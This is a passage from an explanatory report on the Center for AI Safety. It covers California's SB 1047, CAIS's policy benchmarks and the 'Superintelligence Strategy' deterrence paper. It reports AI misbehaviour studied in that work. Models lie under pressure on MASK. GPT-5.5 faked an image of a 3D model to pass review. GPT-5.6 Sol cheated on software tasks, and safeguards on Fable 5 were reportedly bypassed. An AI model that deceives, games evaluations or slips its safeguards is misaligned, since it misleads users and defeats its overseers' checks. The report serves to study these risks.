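|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; a nine-member board within an existing agency |
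| Standard of care | Developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers take "reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Penalties before any harm | Available for a wide range of violations | Mostly limited to imminent threats to public safety |

Anthropic's Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Musk, whose company xAI had Hendrycks as an adviser, said it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

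The Statement's signatories therefore split over the bill. Altman had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but his company opposed one of the first serious attempts to do so by law. Amodei gave the bill only qualified support after securing changes. Because the Statement proposed no policy, CAIS could collect signatures easily, but signing it committed nobody to any particular law.

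The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in late August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9.

### Objections and replies

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and alter them, were among the most worried. They cannot shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, and they feared being held responsible for what strangers did with it. Li argued that this would hurt universities and small companies, which depend on open-weight models. Wiener replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and that anyone whose changes to a model passed the $10 million spending threshold would become responsible for it. This resolved the shutdown problem, but the original developer still faced a risk if someone cheaply removed a model's safeguards, because doing so would cost far less than $10 million.

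Start-up investors said the bill would burden new companies. The sponsors pointed to the $100 million threshold, which very few companies could reach. Opponents also warned that developers would leave California, but the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state, so moving would not have exempted them unless they also gave up Californian customers.

OpenAI argued that Congress should make the rules, particularly where national security was at stake, because differing state laws would slow American companies down. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. He cited data privacy, where California had legislated after Congress failed to.

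Some opponents considered the tests too immature to write into law. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley on the House science committee, thought the bill gave too much weight to hypothetical dangers before NIST had developed standards. The sponsors answered that the largest companies had already promised to test their models for such dangers, so the bill mostly required them to keep that promise. CAIS's own criticism of safety benchmarks that year lent some support to the opponents' objection. A "reasonable care" standard can adapt as knowledge improves, but a court would still have needed a way to decide what a careful developer should have known.

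Some critics also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools.

### The veto and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data, and so put strict rules on large models even for simple tasks.

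The investors feared that the bill would reach too many companies, while he worried that it would miss dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would have eased his concern but added to theirs. The bill let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, which partly addressed his objection, but the $100 million cost test would have remained. In 2024, size was a rough guide to a model's general ability, but a poor guide to what a small model trained specifically on biology could do.

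The bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on safety legislation (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The group's leaders included Li, who had opposed the bill, and Cuéllar, who had signed the Statement.

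In September 2025 Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, mandatory outside audit or general duty to take reasonable care. It resembles the reporting half of SB 1047, and a company can comply by honestly describing what it does.

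SB 813, the 2026 measure, has a different origin from SB 1047. Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025 as a scheme for the state to approve private organisations that would check developers' safety practices. Like SB 1047, his original proposal used outside inspection, but it made inspection voluntary and rewarded developers with some protection in lawsuits, whereas SB 1047 would have increased their legal exposure.

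### Did the veto send CAIS to Washington?

The Action Fund was active in Washington before the California bill existed, having registered federal lobbyists a year earlier. In July 2024 CAIS and the Fund held a launch reception on Capitol Hill for more than 100 guests. According to Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event featuring CAIS’ Dan Hendrycks* (2024), the Republican congressman French Hill gave the opening remarks. The Democratic senator Brian Schatz also spoke. CAIS was already preparing for a change of government. Its *Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy*, published before the election, noted the Republican promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and said Donald Trump might drop the order's reporting and testing requirements.

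The security arguments were not new either, since the Statement had already mentioned nuclear war and SB 1047's definition of critical harm had included weapons. So the veto cannot have started the move towards federal or security arguments, though it may have sped it up. Encode and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53 with a new partner, the Secure AI Project, but the Action Fund did not. Calvin moved to Encode and continued to work on state law there. The Fund rewrote its statement of purpose around American leadership and national security.

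Only the order of events suggests that the veto caused any of this. The sponsors' own statement instead pointed towards more legislation. Trump's victory five weeks later is at least as good an explanation for the new wording, since it gave Washington lobbyists a reason to talk about American leadership. The Fund may also have learned from the campaign how strong OpenAI's argument for federal regulation was. If powerful AI is a matter of national security, a state legislature is an awkward place to regulate it, and export controls on AI chips, which the Fund later took up, are a federal power.

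## Benchmarks made for policymakers

A government that wants to restrict an AI model, or the chips used to train one, needs evidence of what the models can do, but few officials can get that from a technical paper. Since 2024, CAIS and its partners (often Scale AI) have published benchmarks whose results a legislator can follow.

Researchers turn a benchmark score into a policy argument in stages. First, they choose a capability that officials already fear, such as skill in handling viruses, or already understand, such as paid work. Next, they measure how well people do the same task, because a score of 44% is hard to interpret without knowing whether an expert would get 20% or 90%. Then they publish one number and repeat the test on each new model. Officials who don't know how the models work can then point out that AI has overtaken the experts, or that it does six times as much of the paid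 work as it did a year ago.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this use of measurement a "simple policy intervention that works well" in *Import AI 446* (Clark, 2026). He was discussing an argument by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that better measuring tools make technical rules cheaper to comply with. Clark has a professional interest in the idea because he has built measurement teams at Anthropic.

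In the 2021 research agenda, benchmarks were for newcomers to the field who needed a problem to work on. Later benchmarks still serve researchers, but several are also for officials.

| Benchmark | Released | Task | Size | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | March 2024 | Answer questions related to weapons and cyberattacks | 3,668 questions | The same model before and after engineers remove the knowledge |
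| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Answer very hard academic questions | 2,500 questions | Answers from the experts who wrote the questions |
| MASK | March 2025 | Stay honest under pressure to lie | 1,500 examples | The model's own answer without pressure |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | Solve practical problems in a virology laboratory | 279 questions in the version used in 2026 | Virologists answering in their own specialities |
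| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Complete freelance projects | 240 projects | The professional's finished work |
| AGI score | October 2025 | Pass tests in ten cognitive domains | Ten domains, 10% each | A well-educated adult, set at 100% |

### Hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested models on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public test that asked how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover related knowledge instead. The assumption is that a model that knows the related material is more likely to know the dangerous material too.

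The benchmark can also test a possible remedy called unlearning, which is extra training that removes chosen knowledge from a finished model and leaves the rest. Engineers can give a model the WMDP questions before and after this training, and use a general test such as MMLU to check that its other knowledge is intact. Li and colleagues proposed an unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability. This is more useful to a policymaker than a warning alone, because a regulator could ask developers to remove the knowledge before release. A low score does not guarantee that the knowledge is permanently gone, since someone with the model's weights could try to train it back in.

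The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) compares models with human experts more directly. CAIS made it with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Hendrycks and his co-authors later proposed banning the release of models with expert-level virology skills, and governments would need a test like this to enforce that ban.

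Developers have used the VCT in their own safety reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the language model Beam among the highest-scoring models on the VCT. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that don't require images, and warned that the result doesn't apply to the full test. They also ran the similar Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which SecureBio put the median expert's score below 31%. Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models.

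Critics of such tests can object that causing an outbreak takes much more than answering questions. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, manual skill and time, and the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous content. The best reply is that beginners often lack the kind of troubleshooting advice that the VCT tests. The experts' low scores, even with the internet, also suggest that the answers are hard to look up. But a model that scores twice as high as a virologist is not necessarily twice as dangerous. To measure how much its advice helps, researchers would have to compare how beginners perform on safe laboratory tasks with and without the model.

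### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, Hendrycks's old test, so it could no longer distinguish between them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) was a harder replacement, intended to give scientists and policymakers "a common reference point" for judging what AI can do.

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms, using recent research on medieval pronunciation. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They banned questions about weapons of mass destruction.

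Contributors first had to test their questions on several leading models, and could submit only those the models failed. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped improve them. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final set of 2,500 and kept some other questions private to detect models that had memorised the public ones.

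The first scores were very low. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, answered 8.0%. The highest score was 13.4%, by o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. The models were also badly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence did not match how often they were right. Their calibration errors ranged from 73% to 89%.

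Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were low partly because they had thrown out questions that models could answer. They warned against reading much into small gains near zero. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but said that even a high score would not by itself demonstrate artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the ability to do research independently.

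The missing human score is a bigger problem for policy, because an official who sees that a model scored 8% might wrongly assume that an educated person would pass the exam. The paper describes a gap between AI and human experts, but a specialist in bird anatomy would probably fail the questions on Hebrew and most other subjects. The paper effectively compares each model with about a thousand specialists who each answer only their own questions.

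The exam also contains errors, and the selection process probably added to them. If a contributor submits a question with a wrong answer, a model that solves it correctly will appear to fail, so the question will pass the difficulty check. Reviewers may not catch the mistake if few people know the subject well enough. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

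In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues from the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 questions with outside experts and several AI models. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The 73% of questions that were revised or left unsettled did not all have wrong answers, since some revisions corrected wording, missing information or formatting, and the unsettled questions may be fine. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

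The organisers of the exam had invited the public to report problems after its release and made corrections. A consistent set of questions can still show progress even if some answers are wrong. A model that improves from 10% to 40% has clearly become better at such questions. However, errors lower the highest score a good model can reach. They also distort calibration, because a model that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between the models' confidence and errors in the questions or answers.

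### Paid work

Models that did well on exams often failed at ordinary jobs, and CAIS helped measure how often. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that could be done on a computer, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who supplied the client's instructions, the files and their own finished work. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

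An AI agent receives the same instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects in 240.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of all the projects would fall if clients always chose the cheapest acceptable option. If an AI could do a $200 project for $50, the client would save $150, but if the AI failed, the client would have to pay a professional the full $200. Autoflation expresses the score in terms of money, which may mean more to a finance ministry than a pass rate.

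The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, though it will become more informative as more projects pass.

In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The best rate had grown about sixfold in less than a year. Some of the increase came from a better setup rather than better models. CAIS gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50. CAIS defended these changes as a fairer test of what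 the models could do in practice.

CAIS quickly used the result to make an argument about society. *AISN #76*, an issue of its newsletter for general readers, reported an "exponential" trend and suggested that progress might outrun society's ability to adapt. It gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which differs from the other figure by less than one project. Clark had drawn a similar lesson in Import AI (2026), where he bet that AI would gain economically useful skills faster than people could find new advantages over it. He thought tests like this one would help show whether he was right.

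The press simplified the result further. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* treated a share of the benchmark as a share of the market. The benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes projects that required physical labour or dealing with other people, as well as some kinds of programming that evaluators could not easily check. A 16% pass rate on these projects does not mean that employers could replace 16% of freelancers.

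Human evaluators make the test expensive, so CAIS tried using an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human evaluators. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a 3D model that was actually crude and unfinished. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which AI systems still did poorly, so CAIS kept the human evaluators.

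### A score for general intelligence

People disagree about how close AI is to AGI partly because they mean different things by the term. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose lead author was Hendrycks, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in them. To measure this, the paper draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into many narrower ones. Most modern IQ tests follow it.

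The AGI score has ten parts, each worth up to 10 percentage points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 was strong in several areas that depend on knowledge but, like other models at the time, could barely store new long-term memories.

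Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. An AI with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would get nine points for those two domains, even though a system that cannot retain anything new is hardly generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers a different way to combine the ten scores, which gives more weight to severe weaknesses. It replaces the ordinary average with

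(average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score in each domain and p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Suppose an AI scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the other. Its ordinary average is 82%, but if p is −1 the result is only 50%.

The weights affect how far away AGI appears to be, which is what a policymaker following the score wants to know. They do not affect the definition of AGI, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%. Publishing all ten results helps, since readers can see a serious weakness for themselves. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out other choices that the psychological theory does not settle, including how to adapt human tests to machines and which memory aids to allow. Different choices could make the same model look considerably nearer to AGI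 or further from it.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

A regulator who asks companies to improve their safety scores needs to know that the scores measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable.

"Safetywashing" calculated a single capability score for each model from 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. It used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of test results on which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in results.

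They then ranked the models by capability and by performance on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. They adjusted the scores so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, American students' scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two university admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

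| Benchmark | Intended measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
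| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful pursuit of power in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and advertise this as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. They expected companies to be most tempted to do this under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

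A property can still be important if it correlates highly with capabilities. People benefit, for example, if more capable models make fewer factual mistakes. A high correlation suggests only that the problem may shrink as companies improve their models anyway, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as the paper acknowledges. The study left out anomaly and trojan detection, two of the problems CAIS had promoted most in its early years, because they lacked well-established benchmarks.

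Larger models cannot get a better safety score on WMDP just by being more capable, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing. But the correlation between capability and WMDP safety scores is so strongly negative that, unless developers remove the hazardous knowledge, WMDP ranks models in much the same order as an ordinary capability test. It is useful to a regulator to the extent that it shows which developers have removed that knowledge or stopped their models from revealing it.

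MASK followed the paper's advice to separate safety from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argued that many supposed honesty tests measured accuracy. A model can be wrong without lying if it doesn't know the truth, and knowing the truth doesn't stop it from lying. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms to find out what it believed. Then they put it in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They counted the answer as a lie if it contradicted the ones the model gave to the neutral questions.

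*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of situation, which include inventing statistics, defending an earlier falsehood and writing disinformation on request. Among the ten models in the paper's main comparison, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Many evaded the question, which did not count as lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%).

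MASK has its own weaknesses. Its automated scoring matched human labels in 86% of 150 sampled examples. MASK calls a consistent answer a "belief" as a practical convention, without claiming that models believe things as people do. And a model that writes disinformation on request may be showing obedience as much as dishonesty. Both are concerns for a regulator, but they may need different remedies.

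### The AI Dashboard

In late 2025 CAIS brought many of these tests together in an online AI Dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard ranks models by their average results in text, vision and risk. The text index covers coding, running computer systems, reasoning, expert knowledge and text adventure games. The vision index covers tasks such as navigation, intuitive physics and puzzles. CAIS runs the tests itself, so readers do not have to rely on figures from different companies. The dashboard also tracks the AGI score, the Remote Labor Index and how often drivers have to take over from Tesla's self-driving software.

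The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One uses questions from the VCT to see how readily a model helps with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The others measure resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, lying on MASK, deception in MACHIAVELLI's text games and harmful behaviour in another set of games. When the dashboard launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score of the leading models, at 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best text and vision scores but ranked ninth on the Risk Index.

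Like the AGI score, the Risk Index is an average, which can hide important differences. If a company cut its model's score on the virology questions by 30 points, the index would fall by five, even if the model lied as often as before. A regulator worried about biological weapons should look at the virology result rather than the average. The index also gives equal weight to overconfidence on exam questions and help with pathogens, though overconfidence seems less dangerous.

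Another limitation of the overconfidence test is that calibration does not measure how often a model makes things up, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains. A model that gave every answer 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong and the worst possible score if they were all right. CAIS accurately described this part of the index as a measure of overconfidence, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of false answers.

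CAIS has since begun measuring models' tendency to cheat. Its newsletter of 29 September 2026 mentioned a new benchmark for this, probably CheatBench, which CAIS lists among its publications for that month. In July, CAIS had told readers that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. Cheating is a safety problem and also makes other benchmark scores less trustworthy.

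### Who uses the scores

Developers and researchers use these tests. Beam's developers reported VCT results, and Zhai and colleagues described Humanity's Last Exam as a widely used basis for claims about models' reasoning. Evidence that a government or legislature has acted on a CAIS score is harder to find. Sometimes policy influenced CAIS's work instead. The weapons section of *Safetywashing*, for example, took its definitions from a federal executive action and state legislation.

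The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards against searching for software vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety did not mention any benchmark score in its account of the decision. Officials may find a demonstrated failure in one model more persuasive than an average over hundreds of questions. Benchmarks may still affect how seriously officials take such a failure, but such influence leaves little public evidence.

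The scores probably affect developers more directly than policymakers, which creates a problem for an organisation that wants to reduce risk. Ren and colleagues described a benchmark as both a diagnosis that can guide policy and a competition between developers. Humanity's Last Exam gave companies a new target just as MMLU was becoming too easy. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to avoid work that made AI generally more capable, but a popular capability benchmark could encourage such work.

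CAIS can reply that companies would compete to build more capable models anyway, and that the public is better off knowing how capable those models have become. Its private questions and projects also make it harder for models to score well by memorising answers. But companies can still train models on similar questions or freelance work, which may raise scores more than general ability. Competition on MASK or the virology refusal test, by contrast, could be useful if developers responded by making their models more honest or less helpful to attackers. CAIS has less control over how developers respond than over which test it chooses, because a company can also lower its model's lying rate on MASK by training it to avoid the question.

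## Superintelligence Strategy and the threat of mutual sabotage

SB 1047 would have put legal duties on companies, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a strategy for states. It argued that a country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and said that with some care the standoff could keep the great powers from racing to build superintelligence.

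### Publication and audience

*Superintelligence Strategy* came out in two versions in the first week of March. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarised the paper for general readers and recommended the longer "expert version" to policy professionals. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the expert version to a public archive of research papers on 7 March and revised it on 14 April.

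Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that a congressional commission had already proposed, in November 2024, a government programme to build superintelligence first, modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Reporters therefore presented the paper mainly as a warning against that idea, as Nolan (2025) did for Fortune in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*.

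Hendrycks and Schmidt also wrote an article for *Time*, published online as *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* and in the issue of 24 March 2025 as *A Cold War Model for AI*. It opened with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in January had alarmed American politicians. Hendrycks and Schmidt urged the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes, tighten export controls on AI chips, and manufacture more chips at home. They said that China or Russia might threaten American projects in the same way, but all their advice was for the United States.

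In the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Krovi, the fund's executive director, called the paper "not a theoretical exercise" and said policymakers must put it into action.

Hendrycks explained the timing in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). He said that models trained to reason were improving quickly at software engineering and science, and that China had nearly caught up with the United States. He thought AI might become a much more prominent issue by mid-year, and he wanted there to be "at least something lying around" when people asked what to do. He and Mazeika had quoted a similar phrase from Milton Friedman in 2022 when discussing safety methods, and he was now applying the idea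 to a plan for governments.

### The three parts of the strategy

The strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant to discourage rival states from trying to build superintelligence alone. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities, model weights and chips from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness means making a country stronger without seeking a monopoly, such as by producing its own AI chips.

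Hendrycks told Frazier why deterrence and nonproliferation need to be separate. An AI with expert skill in virology would help a terrorist far more than a superpower, which already has nuclear weapons. The superpowers therefore share an interest in keeping such an AI from others, and have little reason to sabotage each other over it. Superintelligence is different because it could let one superpower overcome another.

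This division also fits the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks. Nonproliferation addresses malicious use, while deterrence addresses AI races and the rogue AIs they might produce.

### Why a rival's project is a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that if a state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project. A state that kept control of the system could use it to overpower them, and losing control would endanger every country, including the state's allies. Rivals don't have to agree on whether advanced AI can be controlled to see the project as a threat.

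The danger from a controlled superintelligence depends partly on whether it could stop a nuclear power from striking back after an attack. Hendrycks told Frazier that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help design a good missile defence. A state with those advantages might be able to attack without suffering much retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) puts more weight on speed of invention than on any particular weapon. A country with sole access to superhuman scientists could keep developing new weapons faster than others could respond. The paper argues that promises of peaceful use would not reassure anyone, since Russia would not stake its survival on an American promise.

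The argument relies on intelligence recursion to explain why a lead of a few months would cause such alarm. Hendrycks gave the example of a company that replaces about 200 human researchers with 100,000 AI copies, each working at 100 times human speed. That is nominally a 50,000-fold increase in research labour. The actual gain would be much smaller, because experiments need chips and take time to run, but it could still turn a short lead into a long one.

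Loss of control also seems most likely during recursion. Hendrycks said that Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he called the three most cited AI researchers, all thought humans might lose control of the process.

However, a government will feel threatened only if it believes that superintelligence is possible and that a rival is getting close to it. Hendrycks acknowledged that many officials did not yet believe this. He expected more of them to adopt the view of what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", that AI is very powerful and could automate much of the economy within the decade.

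### Why rivals could stop it

Frontier AI projects need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Hendrycks pointed out that satellites would see a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Hendrycks and Khoja added that the largest sites would be hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

Data centres are also hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that burying them to protect against missiles would add years to construction and take money away from chips. Rivals could interfere during the building work, and an underground site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The supply chain for advanced chips is another weak point, because a few companies and countries control most of it.

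Hendrycks told Frazier that making secrecy strict enough to protect American AI companies from a superpower's intelligence service would take many years and make the companies less competitive. For example, they might have to require security clearances for all their researchers and would lose many of the foreign scientists they rely on. He also thought such secrecy would make the standoff less stable, since a country that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst.

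That advice seems to conflict with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, under which developers should guard model weights like classified intelligence. The two aims are compatible only if security is good enough to stop a terrorist group but still lets a superpower watch and interfere. Setting security at that level would be difficult, because most improvements that stop a skilled criminal also make a government's work harder. And if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, someone else can steal them from that service.

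If a bid for dominance is threatening, visible and vulnerable, a rival has the motive and the means to disable it. The state considering the bid can foresee this and may decide not to try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a reciprocal slowdown. Under mutual deterrence, each side still tries to slow the other, but it also restrains its own work instead of speeding it up as it would in a race.

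*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff, the "Threat of Sabotage", as one of several ways the world might manage advanced AI. States would restrain themselves to avoid provoking an attack. The standoff is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Otherwise, a state may believe it can finish its project before anyone stops it.

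### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is the default, meaning that states are or will be in this standoff whether or not they sign an agreement. It also advises governments to maintain the standoff deliberately and make it safer.

They stated the claim with varying strength. In the abstract of the expert version, they wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" that AI superpowers face. In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to become the default as nations recognized the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms.

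One way to reconcile these statements is to separate ability from intention. Several governments could probably disrupt a large AI project today, so the vulnerability already exists. But deterrence also requires that they be willing to do so and that their rivals know they are willing, and in March 2025 there was little public sign of either. The descriptive claim is therefore more plausible as a forecast than as an account of the present. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also treats it as a forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, namely that great powers will fear for their survival and forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence.

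*Superintelligence Strategy* could also help bring about the standoff it forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that MAIM could work without a treaty as long as states recognised their situation, and a widely read paper could help officials recognise it.

In its answers to likely questions, *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks on AI projects and says the threat is meant to make them unnecessary. But a threat works only if others believe it, so governments that follow the advice must still prepare for sabotage and be willing to carry it out. A government could accept the paper's forecast but reject this advice, for example if it preferred to negotiate limits first.

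### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile actions in order of severity. Cold War strategists used such lists to think about how a crisis might grow and where it might stop. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five main steps:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the project without an open confrontation.
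3. Overt cyberattacks, which visibly disrupt it.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

With several steps available, a government worried about a rival's project can start with a mild one, short of war, and wait for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja described mild interference as a way for a state to show its growing discomfort and its readiness to go further. The rival could then stop, negotiate or explain that the project is harmless.

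Covert sabotage is poorly suited to sending that message. If it looks like an ordinary technical fault, the rival will repair the fault and continue. If the rival suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, it won't know who sent the warning and may retaliate against a bystander. A state that wants to warn its rival therefore has to reveal its involvement somehow, even though secrecy made the sabotage seem less dangerous.

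Hendrycks thought that physical attacks would be "pretty needless", since cyberattacks could do the job, so he wanted the United States to improve its spying and cyber capabilities. A country with effective low-level options does not have to threaten missile strikes. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

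### Measures to keep the standoff stable

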